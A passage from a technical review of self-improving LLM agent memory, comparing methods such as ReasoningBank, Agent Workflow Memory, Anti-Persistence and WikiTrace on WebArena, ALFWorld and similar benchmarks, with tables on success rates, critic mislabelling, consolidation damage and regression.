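An agent with memory uses extra computation that a plain agent could use to do more work. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri and colleagues allowed a plain agent up to 15 steps per task and three memory methods up to 10. The memory methods used the computation saved by the lower limit to judge attempts and to write and read memories. A simple rule also removed duplicated text from the web pages that the plain agent read.

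Besides ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, the comparison included Agent Skill Induction, which stores short programs that carry out a series of actions on a website. The next table gives average success over four WebArena sites and three runs, with tokens per task, in thousands, in brackets.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
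| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average with every model. It also used the fewest tokens with Gemini and Qwen, but with GPT-5.4-mini it used about 11% more than ReasoningBank.

The extra steps explain only part of the plain agent's lead. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran it with Gemini, the standard ten steps and unaltered pages. Its results on the four sites average 41.4%, still two points above ReasoningBank with the same step limit. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, the plain agent and ReasoningBank tied at 55.6%, but that comparison used only Qwen.

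### Mislabelled attempts in the store

Hajimiri and colleagues also compared the labels stored in ReasoningBank with WebArena's official scoring. On shopping tasks, 52.9% of the attempts that Gemini labelled successes had failed, as had 59.5% of those that GPT labelled successes. The acceptance rates and verifier gains below are calculated from the published counts, which do not cover the GitLab site. "Store administration" refers to the pages that a shop's staff use.

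| Model and site | "Success" labels that were wrong | "Failure" labels that were wrong | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shopping | 52.9% | 40.7% | 55% | 48% | 3 points |
| Gemini, store administration | 42.6% | 40.4% | 56% | 39% | 9 points |
| Gemini, Reddit | 30.2% | 25.3% | 54% | 15% | 31 points |
| GPT, shopping | 59.5% | 18.4% | 55% | 29% | 14 points |
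| GPT, store administration | 48.1% | 25.2% | 52% | 25% | 18 points |
| GPT, Reddit | 60.0% | 17.4% | 35% | 14% | 18 points |

On shopping tasks, Gemini approved 55% of its successful attempts and 48% of its failed ones, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether an attempt had succeeded. GPT was a better judge on these tasks, but a larger share of its "success" labels was wrong. Its agent failed more often, and the precision formula from an earlier section predicts that an agent that succeeds less will store a larger share of failed attempts. The figures for GPT on Reddit are based on only about 20 "success" labels per run.

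On Reddit, 11% of Agent Workflow Memory's extractions with Gemini and 19% with GPT came from failed attempts, compared with 42% for both models on the store-administration site. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that the lower share on Reddit may help explain why the method did better there. With Gemini, it matched the plain agent on Reddit.

They attribute the judges' errors to missing evidence. A judge sees the agent's reasoning and reply, and sometimes the final page, but not the earlier pages the agent visited, so it cannot tell whether the agent read a figure on a page or made it up. A stronger model would have the same problem. Showing the judge every page might take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task, and judging the attempt would then cost more than the attempt itself.

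The agents mentioned at least one retrieved lesson in more than 95% of tasks with Gemini and 75% with GPT. Following a lesson can be harmful even when the lesson is sound. When asked for the five best-selling products of 2023, one agent followed a lesson about handling ties and got fourth and fifth place wrong. The plain agent read the correct list from the same report.

### Why the findings differ

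Newer models may have less to learn from this kind of memory. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that these models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that earlier memories supplied. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Its GPT-5-mini agent solved 55.3% of the same 684 WebArena tasks without memory, slightly more than the 53.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached with ReasoningBank.

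Mistakes by the judge cannot be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues found a model judge too noisy, so they gave the memory-writing model the true outcome of each attempt. Even so, ReasoningBank raised success on the full WebArena benchmark only from 54.8% to 56.3%. If memory had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Agent Workflow Memory lowered success by 0.7 percentage points.

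The number of runs matters because memory makes results less repeatable. An early success or failure changes the store, which then changes later attempts. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. They note that most studies of web agents report only one run, though their own study and that of Hajimiri and colleagues used three. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains that Ouyang and colleagues found, since success rose with all three models and in all five groups of tasks.

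The step limits also differed. Ouyang and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task, and their agent without memory took 13.3 on average on GitLab. A limit of ten would have cut many of those attempts short. Hajimiri and colleagues tried higher limits with Qwen on three sites, allowing 15 steps for the memory methods and 20 for the plain agent. The plain agent still did slightly better, solving 48.6% of tasks against 47.4% for the best memory method, but they did not test a limit of 30.

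Ouyang and colleagues added memory to an otherwise identical agent, but Hajimiri and colleagues ran ReasoningBank in its own published code and the plain agent in other code, with different prompts and less randomness in the model's choices. Some of the plain agent's lead over ReasoningBank may come from those differences.

The ReasoningBank experiments are therefore good evidence that self-judged memory helped the models of 2025. The later comparison is better evidence for a developer who has a newer model and a fixed budget, and it supports using that budget for more steps. Hajimiri and colleagues limit that conclusion to the benchmarks they tested, where tasks are mostly self-contained, so an agent seldom needs information from many earlier ones. Memory might help more in a long deployment with many similar tasks. Their argument also does not apply to stores that developers build in advance,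 because the work of building one is spread over many later uses.

Real use could also be harder than either study suggests, because WebArena's standard order puts easier tasks first. Ye and colleagues' agent without memory solved around 75% of the early tasks, but fewer than 40% of those after about the first 150. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered success by 4.5 points on average instead of raising it. An agent that gets hard tasks early has fewer successes to learn from, and a self-judging agent would also mislabel more failures as successes.

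The experiments of Xiong and colleagues are still the strongest evidence for choosing between self-judgement and external verification, because only the judge changed. However, they used an older, weaker model and stored whole attempts, so the size of the advantage could be quite different for a current agent that stores lessons.

### Where external checks fail

Running a program against tests is an external check, but it is reliable only if the tests' expected results are correct. Agents often write their own tests, so the model can make the same mistake in the program and in the expected results. In the Reflexion experiments, using self-written tests helped on three sets of programming problems and hurt on a fourth.

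| Problems | Success without Reflexion | Passing programs that were correct | Verifier gain | Success with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 98.6% | 18 points | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60.0% | 87% | 27 points | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 84% | 13 points | 75.4% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 83.7% | 4 points | 77.1% |

The tests were about equally reliable on the Python and Rust versions of MBPP, yet Reflexion improved results in Rust and worsened them in Python. The model was already right 80.1% of the time in Python, so a passing test added little. Shinn and colleagues also report that 59% of the Python programs that failed the model's tests on MBPP were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Each time a correct program failed, the agent went back to revise code that already worked.

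A check can also measure the wrong thing. Agent Skill Induction tests a new program by having the agent attempt a task with it. If the program fails but the agent finishes the task by other means and the attempt passes, the program is still stored. On shopping tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Hajimiri and colleagues found that 72% of new programs failed at the first call. The method still approved more than half of these failed programs, which made up 39% of all the programs it tested.

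Even a program that passes a test may work only for the case tested. One stored program for filling in refund requests always enters the same complaint, that the product broke after three days of use. It would pass a test on a customer with that complaint but enter false information for anyone with a different complaint.

Reliable verdicts are also hard to obtain in large numbers, especially from people. Under the known-answer rule, the health-records agent of Xiong and colleagues received a verdict on each of 2,392 tasks, but a company that deploys an agent may get far fewer. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) simulates an expert who watches the agent attempt ten tasks and says which it did correctly. After those ten, the agent would have to judge its own work or use some check that is easier to obtain.

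Some work has no simple test. Shinn and colleagues list programs whose correct output is hard to specify in advance because it is random, depends on the hardware or relies on an outside service, or because the program does several things at once. Outside programming, two people may disagree about whether an agent's summary of a long report is good, and either verdict could shape what the agent stores.

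External verification can lose some or all of its value when a model has to turn a correct verdict into a lesson. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions, then gave the same model the correct answers and had it act as a critic, explaining why each response was right or wrong and drawing a general lesson. The critic sometimes kept to its own mistaken view even after seeing the correct answer. To reduce this, they required it to restate the correct answer and say whether the response was right before explaining anything, which they report substantially reduced the problem.

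With that format, self-critique improved accuracy beyond what the known answers achieved alone. Across six models and seven datasets, a memory of critiques and a summary of them raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over no memory, and by 4.6 points over a memory of only the questions and correct answers.

The same arrangement can give a wrong answer key a lot of influence. Hassell and colleagues had critics explain and defend false answers, then showed each explanation to a model as it answered the same question. On a task of sorting items by several conditions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% without the explanations to 26.0% with them. A retrieved lesson about a different question might mislead a model less, but the agent could still store an error from the answer key along with a persuasive argument for it.

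## How do wrong lessons in memory affect later tasks?

A wrong lesson can make an agent fail tasks that it would solve without memory, and the agent can then draw more wrong lessons from those failures. The damage depends on how often the agent retrieves and follows the lesson, and whether it ever encounters evidence against it.

### The path of an error

In the orders example, one mistake could travel through the store like this:

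1. The critic approves the 410-dollar total for March, and the model stores the lesson "the orders page lists all orders".
2. A week later, an employee asks what another customer, who has 35 orders, spent in April. The question resembles the earlier one, so the system retrieves the lesson and adds it to the agent's prompt.
3. The agent follows the lesson, adds up the April orders on the first page and never opens the second.
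4. The critic has the same lesson in its prompt, so it treats the first page as the full list and approves the new total.
5. From this approved attempt, the model extracts another lesson: "to find a month's spending, add up that month's orders on the orders page".

The store now holds two lessons that seem to support each other but rest on the same unchecked assumption. Some systems don't show the critic the retrieved lessons, but the agent may repeat a lesson in its reasoning, which the critic reads.

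Real agents make the mistake in step 3. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines regressions with ReasoningBank on WebArena, which are tasks that the agent solves without memory but fails with it. When a lesson suggested that an item should exist or that an action should work, agents often jumped to a conclusion, skipped checks or stopped early.

*MemDoctor* (2026) offers evidence on step 4 from an experiment that planted errors in the memory of a model that handles text and images. The model's failure rate was 43 percentage points higher with wrong values than with harmless edits, and it cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. When asked to look for a fault without being told that the answer was wrong, it found none in two-thirds of these cases. When told, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record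 seemed to support the answer. The planted errors were false facts, not lessons, but a critic that accepts a false lesson has much the same problem.

Wrong lessons like this one enter a store in three main ways. The critic may approve a failed attempt, the model may misread why an attempt succeeded or failed, or later rewriting may drop the conditions under which a true lesson holds. The orders lesson came from a failed attempt that the critic approved. Such approvals are common, as the previous section showed for WebArena's shopping tasks, and they can cause the mistake behind a failure to be stored as advice.

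### The right verdict and the wrong cause

A model that correctly judges whether an attempt succeeded must still guess which of its actions mattered. The airline agent in the study by Zhu and colleagues knew that its payment had failed but blamed the order of its steps. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a similar error in board games. An agent blamed the position where it ran out of good moves, although much earlier decisions had lost the game. Even among lessons that improve results on the task at hand, many contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly, according to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026).

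Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 in *Honest Lying*. The agents did household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, where they learned only whether an attempt had passed or failed. Fifty tasks needed at least one reflection, and on 16 of them the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One agent was told to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though it saw the correct task at the start of every attempt.

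More specific feedback seemed to help. Agents got stuck this way on 32% of the ALFWorld tasks and 82% of a set of shopping tasks, but only 17% of programming problems, where failing tests showed what had gone wrong. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, though the same two had taken seven and eight tries with its reflections. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, so bad reflections cannot be the only reason for those failures. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object but solved only two of the 16.

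A model can also misjudge the cause of a failure that happened by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool happened to fail, then wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model was given that lesson, the full record of both tools and a report of the last failure, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

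The instructions for writing the lesson were part of the problem. ReasoningBank's prompt for failures tells the model to give a cause, so a model tends to supply one even when the failure was only bad luck. Nakayashiki tried a single prompt for successes and failures that let the model say that nothing needed to change, and the share of worse choices fell to 3.1%.

### When rewriting removes a lesson's conditions

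A lesson can also start out true and become false. Many systems regularly merge new lessons with old ones, a step called consolidation. Suppose the shop's agent stores the true lesson "a customer with 20 orders or fewer has one orders page". A later merge might shorten this to "customers have one orders page". The agent's memory would then contain much the same false rule as before, even though the critic made no mistake.

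Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied consolidation when the original experience was useful. In the clearest tests, the models worked from known solutions, so bad attempts could not explain a decline in performance. The tasks included household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), work with everyday apps (AppWorld) and puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids (ARC-AGI Stream).

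The main comparison was between three update schedules: consolidating all the experience in one pass, consolidating each type of task separately, and streaming, which means updating the memory after every small batch. Streaming is closest to how a working agent learns, but on ALFWorld it scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass over the same trajectories.

With streaming, memory typically helped more at first and then less. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked after about 20 steps and then declined until step 100, sometimes falling below its score without memory. On WebShop, the score with Agent Workflow Memory fell from 0.64 with 8 stored examples to 0.20 with 128, which was also the score without memory.

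In one test, GPT-5.4 consolidated into memory the known solutions to 19 grid puzzles that it had already solved without memory. It then solved only 10 of them using the memory from ten rounds of streaming, compared with 18 using a memory built in a single pass.

This test probably overstates the damage. The model started at 100% because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that it had solved, and a model doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. The difference between schedules also shrank when they repeated the test ten times. On average, the model solved 70.0% of the puzzles with a single pass and 55.8% with streaming. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of these on average without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

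Keeping episodes separate often worked better than turning them into general lessons. The next table shows ALFWorld success rates, averaged over four runs. In the "separate logs" column, the system stored a summary of each attempt and never merged it with others. In ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model keeps revising a text of strategies.

| Model | No memory | Separate logs | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
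|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6% | 91.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.5% | 81.9% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

On AppWorld, a version of ACE had the best result with two of four models. With Qwen3.5-27B it scored 76%, against 73% for the best set of separate logs, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it scored 74% against 70%.

To find out which part of consolidation causes the harm, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could see and do as it wrote lessons from one grid puzzle at a time. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types.

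| Memory after 400 steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can add but not change | 50.0% |
| Lessons it can add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Lessons it can add, with earlier ones hidden from it | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

In this table, forbidding rewriting gained about 7 points and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging step. Old lessons seem to have misled the model as it wrote new ones, even though each new solution it read was correct. This harm may be limited to very frequent updates, since hiding the earlier lessons made results slightly worse with eight puzzles per update.

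Stored lessons can lose the conditions under which they apply. Models merged puzzles that needed different rules, and in ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean it first. In WebShop, one stored routine kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that routine alone raised the success rate.

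Reports on other systems support this. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that, in a memory system used in IBM products, compressing memory into a checklist removed most of its value, because that value lay in lessons about one-off situations. *KEEPER* (2026) describes false claims that survive each rewrite of a memory because the model copies them from the previous version.

Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control of their own memory in a coding tool and tested each on 50 puzzles.

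| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is likely by chance, because that score is the highest of several noisy ones. Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their scores without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its own.

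### Errors that outlive the lesson

Deleting a wrong lesson does not undo what the agent did while following it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", a cycle in which a wrong lesson shapes new trajectories and the model then extracts the same wrong lesson from them. Error propagation, by contrast, requires the agent to retrieve the stored error itself.

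Suppose a developer finds the false lesson "the orders page lists all orders" and deletes it. The lesson about adding up a month's orders remains in memory, and so does the April trajectory, which the critic marked as a success. Even if the developer deletes both lessons, the model may later review its successful attempts, notice that they all stopped at the first page, and write the false lesson again. A count of supporting attempts would make the lesson look well founded, although all of them stem from one mistake.

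Wang and colleagues express the chance that one round of extraction adds another bad lesson in this way as a product of three probabilities:

$$P = q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the model works from at least one trajectory made with a bad lesson in the prompt. If it does, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is also bad, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system then stores it. With invented values of $q = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.6$, the chance that all three happen is 12%. A filter on new lessons lowers only $\eta$. Deleting the old lesson prevents it from affecting more trajectories, but leaves the ones it has already affected in the store.

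Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and writes new guidance for each task.

1. The system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and checks which way of using memory worked best on them.
2. It chooses one of four options: show the agent past trajectories directly, extract patterns of action from successes, write a plan based on successes, or write warnings based on failures.
3. It retrieves up to five suitable trajectories, plus one success for contrast if it is writing warnings. Unless it shows them directly, the model turns them into guidance for the current task.
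4. After the attempt, the system stores the trajectory and its outcome and discards the guidance.

For the choice in step 2, each option receives a score,

$$\text{score} = \hat{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of similar tasks and $n$ is the number on which the system used that option. The average reward $\hat{r}$ gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and each success counts slightly less if it needed an extra call to the model. The second term favours options that the system has rarely tried. With ten similar tasks, an option used twice with an average reward of 0.65 scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19.

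Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted 60 to 134 unseen tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
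| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
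| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine settings, even when compared with three other memory methods not shown in the table. In the two exceptions, both with Gemma, Reflexion did better on ALFWorld, reaching 98.0%, and storing both trajectories and lessons did about two points better on ScienceWorld. With Llama on WebShop, Anti-Persistence led by only one point. Averaged over all nine settings, it reached 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for trajectories alone and 49.0% for lessons alone. It averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone.

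A more direct test changed only whether the agent stored or discarded the guidance after each task. In all four settings, discarding it gave better results. With Llama on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, slightly below its result without memory. The differences with Qwen were much smaller, at 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

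Filtering lessons with an outside model helped in only one design. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson before storage, an agent with a memory of lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop, but adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. So lessons that seem sound to a capable reviewer can still reduce an agent's performance.

These results support discarding lessons, but the evidence that wrong lessons lead to more wrong lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. In most of six settings, lessons extracted from trajectories in which the agent had retrieved a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks,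 which would make both the old and the new lessons look harmful. Wang and colleagues also give no group sizes, and they describe the pattern as an association.

The controlled experiments test other steps in this process. In one, Qwen attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and solved 23% without lessons, 40% with correct prewritten lessons and 20% with wrong ones. It therefore solved only about one task fewer with wrong lessons than with none, and the experiment did not test whether it would extract new wrong lessons from those attempts. The grid-puzzle experiment comes closer to testing error reproduction, since it found that earlier lessons affected the quality of new ones. But the model read the old lessons directly, whereas errors can also carry over through trajectories after the old lessons are gone.

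Anti-Persistence also relies on accurate outcome labels, which the benchmarks supplied. If an agent judging its own work had marked the April attempt as a success, the system could retrieve that trajectory and write the same false guidance each time.

### Harm over an agent's lifetime

A wrong lesson does more total harm the longer an agent runs. Zhu and colleagues found that deleting a wrong lesson raised completion by 15 percentage points on the tasks where the agent had retrieved it. If an agent retrieved such a lesson in one task in 100, it would fail about 1.5 extra tasks out of 1,000 and 150 out of 100,000. The failure rate is constant in this calculation, but it would rise if the agent retrieved the lesson in a larger share of tasks or the lesson led it to store copies. Du argues, without measuring it, that one bad reflection in a long-running agent could influence thousands of decisions.

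Longer use does not always make memory worse. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2026) tested Hippocam, a system that consolidates older experience but keeps the originals so that the agent can look up details. Its accuracy at diagnosing diseases from case descriptions rose from 87.3% on the first 150 tasks to 98.7% on the next 150, and its accuracy at choosing software tools rose from 76.0% to 81.3%. The later tasks were different and may have been easier, and the agent saw the correct answer after each task.

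Observations that contradict a lesson can lead a system to correct it. In one Hippocam run, the agent failed to find an apple and a potato before it ran out of moves. After it found the same kinds of object in later tasks, it recorded in memory that the earlier failures were due to the number of moves searching took. The shop's agent could get similar evidence if someone disputed a total or asked about an order that was missing from the first page. Customers with 20 orders or fewer would never provide such evidence.

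A wider range of tasks makes such evidence more likely, but it can also cause confusion. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model puzzles of only one type, its memory worked on exact repeats and failed on simple variations. But mixing several types of task in one update made the memory worse, because the model merged lessons that should have stayed separate. Memory can also do harm when an agent uses it in a new field. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, starting ScienceWorld with memories of household tasks instead of an empty memory lowered ReasoningBank's score from 48.6% to 37.4%, but raised Hippocam's from 55.9% to 75.1%.

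Bad advice affects some models less than others. In Nakayashiki's experiment, five of the 11 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, were largely unaffected by lessons drawn from bad luck. Changing the prompt can also reduce the effect. After consolidation had damaged a memory, Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for a better prompt, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

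On the 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent that ignored every lesson would have avoided about one failure caused by wrong lessons but lost about five successes due to correct ones.

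## How can wrong lessons be caught after they pass the filter?

Later tasks can expose a wrong lesson that the critic approved. The critic usually has only one attempt to judge from, but once the agent has used the lesson on, say, twenty more tasks, a system can check how those tasks went, look for observations that contradict the lesson, or reread the attempt it came from.

A model often can't correctly diagnose what went wrong from a single attempt at a task. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on recordings of agents' attempts at text games, household chores, shopping and travel planning. The models had to say whether anything had gone wrong, find the steps where it did and explain the cause. They were right about whether something had gone wrong about 95% of the time, but got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of cases.

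A partly correct diagnosis may do more harm than a completely wrong one. Huang and colleagues also put agents that had seen a failure into a situation where they could repeat it. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat 48.5% of the time when the model's diagnosis was fully correct and 37.3% of the time when it was not. When the model found the right step but gave the wrong cause, the rate implied by the published figures was only about 21%. The diagnoses may not have caused these differences, because a failure that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to avoid.

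In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested an agent, a small Qwen3 model, on a set of tool-use tasks. The agent solved 40.3% of the tasks without memory, 40.8% when it added lessons from every new attempt to its store, and 44.3% when it added lessons only from successes. The researchers suggest that a single failed attempt often gives too little context to explain the failure.

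### Links to the source attempt

In WikiTrace, the memory system that Lee and colleagues built, the agent can check a lesson against the attempt behind it. The memory has three linked layers:

1. The lesson states what to do, when it applies, which attempt it came from and whether that attempt succeeded.
2. A summary of the attempt lists its key decisions and the observations that support them or, after a failure, the likely causes.
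3. The raw trajectory contains every step, unchanged.

A model writes the summary and up to three lessons for each attempt. The system never merges, edits or deletes lessons, so some may contradict each other.

At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past attempts. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson. It should also look again whenever an action fails.

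Lee and colleagues give an example from the household game ALFWorld of a lesson that conflicts with one of the attempts it was drawn from. The lesson came from ExpeL, an older system that builds a list of rules from successful attempts. According to the lesson, the task of examining an object under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand. In one of the attempts behind this rule, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it on the desk, but the game continued. It ended at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil, which shows that the agent has to hold the object.

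An agent with this rule later had to look at a vase under a lamp. It turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished. It failed, although it could solve the same task without memory. ExpeL had given it the rule without the attempts behind it, so the agent could not check the rule against them.

WikiTrace corrected a similar error in a Minecraft crafting task. A lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the method worked and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no access to their sources followed the wrong one and failed.

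### Gain and regression

An average score can hide the harm that memory does. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. Memory A fixes two of the 20 failures and causes no new ones. Memory B fixes ten but causes eight new ones. Both bring the total to 82, but B could be much worse for a shop whose staff no longer check the kinds of question the agent used to answer correctly.

Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates:

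$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success with memory} \mid \text{failure without memory})$$

$$\text{regression} = P(\text{failure with memory} \mid \text{success without memory})$$

Memory A has a gain of 10% and a regression rate of zero, while Memory B has a gain of 50% and a regression rate of 10%. In the experiments, a task counted as a success without memory if the agent solved it in at least two of three runs.

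The tests covered eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting, everyday apps and customer service. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The middle row of the table shows an agent that had the same lessons as WikiTrace but no access to the sources.

| Memory | Average score | Regression | Gain above a rerun without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 9.7% | 0 |
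| Lessons alone | 87.0% | 6.5% | 27 points |
| Lessons with links (WikiTrace) | 90.2% | 4.5% | 35 points |

The lessons accounted for 7.5 of the 10.7 points of improvement, and the links for the other 3.2. Three older methods, including ReasoningBank, averaged between 80.3% and 81.7%. WikiTrace was the only memory method that matched or beat using no memory on all eight sets.

The 9.7% in the top row comes from running the agent again without memory. An agent doesn't always solve the same task twice, so some apparent regressions happen by chance. Both versions with lessons had lower rates, so the lessons prevented more of these failures than they caused. But the rates don't measure how many failures the lessons caused.

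To estimate this, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and found where they diverged. It attributed the failure to a lesson only if the agent's reasoning referred to that lesson or the agent's actions followed the lesson's steps.

| Cause of failure | All five memory methods | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
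|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The lesson was sound but did not cover this task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent followed a sound lesson but missed a better one | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

By this count, 52% of all failures involved a stored lesson or other item that the agent followed, and 20% of all failures involved one that was wrong. A filter that admitted only true lessons would therefore not have prevented most of the memory-related failures. WikiTrace reduced the number of failures caused by wrong lessons or lessons used outside their scope from 26 to 13. One model assigned the causes by reading the agent's reasoning, which may not show what actually produced a failure. If a lesson influenced the agent but left no sign in its reasoning, the failure would be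 classified as having "no link to memory".

### When the agent checks a lesson

On the household, science and crafting tasks, the agent opened a past attempt or its summary in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. These checks helped most when an action had failed or the agent doubted a lesson. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 10.4 points above lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent corrected a lesson or acted against it in 24% of the runs with a check.

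Lee and colleagues attribute WikiTrace's advantage to its access to the source attempts, but its prompt also encouraged the agent to question lessons. Even in runs where the agent opened none of the attempts, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than with lessons alone and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the agent's greater caution.

Doubt about a lesson prompted only about 8% of the agent's checks, which is a problem for catching confident mistakes like the one in the orders example. If the critic had marked the March attempt a success, the lesson "the orders page lists all orders" would be clear and come from an apparent success. No action would fail when the agent followed it, so the agent would have little reason to open the trajectory, where the footer "Page 1 of 2" contradicts the lesson. WikiTrace avoided part of this problem in the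 experiments because Lee and colleagues gave it the true outcome of every attempt, so it would have marked the March attempt as a failure.

Access to the sources made each task cost 1.17 times as much as using lessons alone. The prompt also grows with the number of lessons, so a large store would need some way to select which lessons to include.

### Requiring several episodes as evidence

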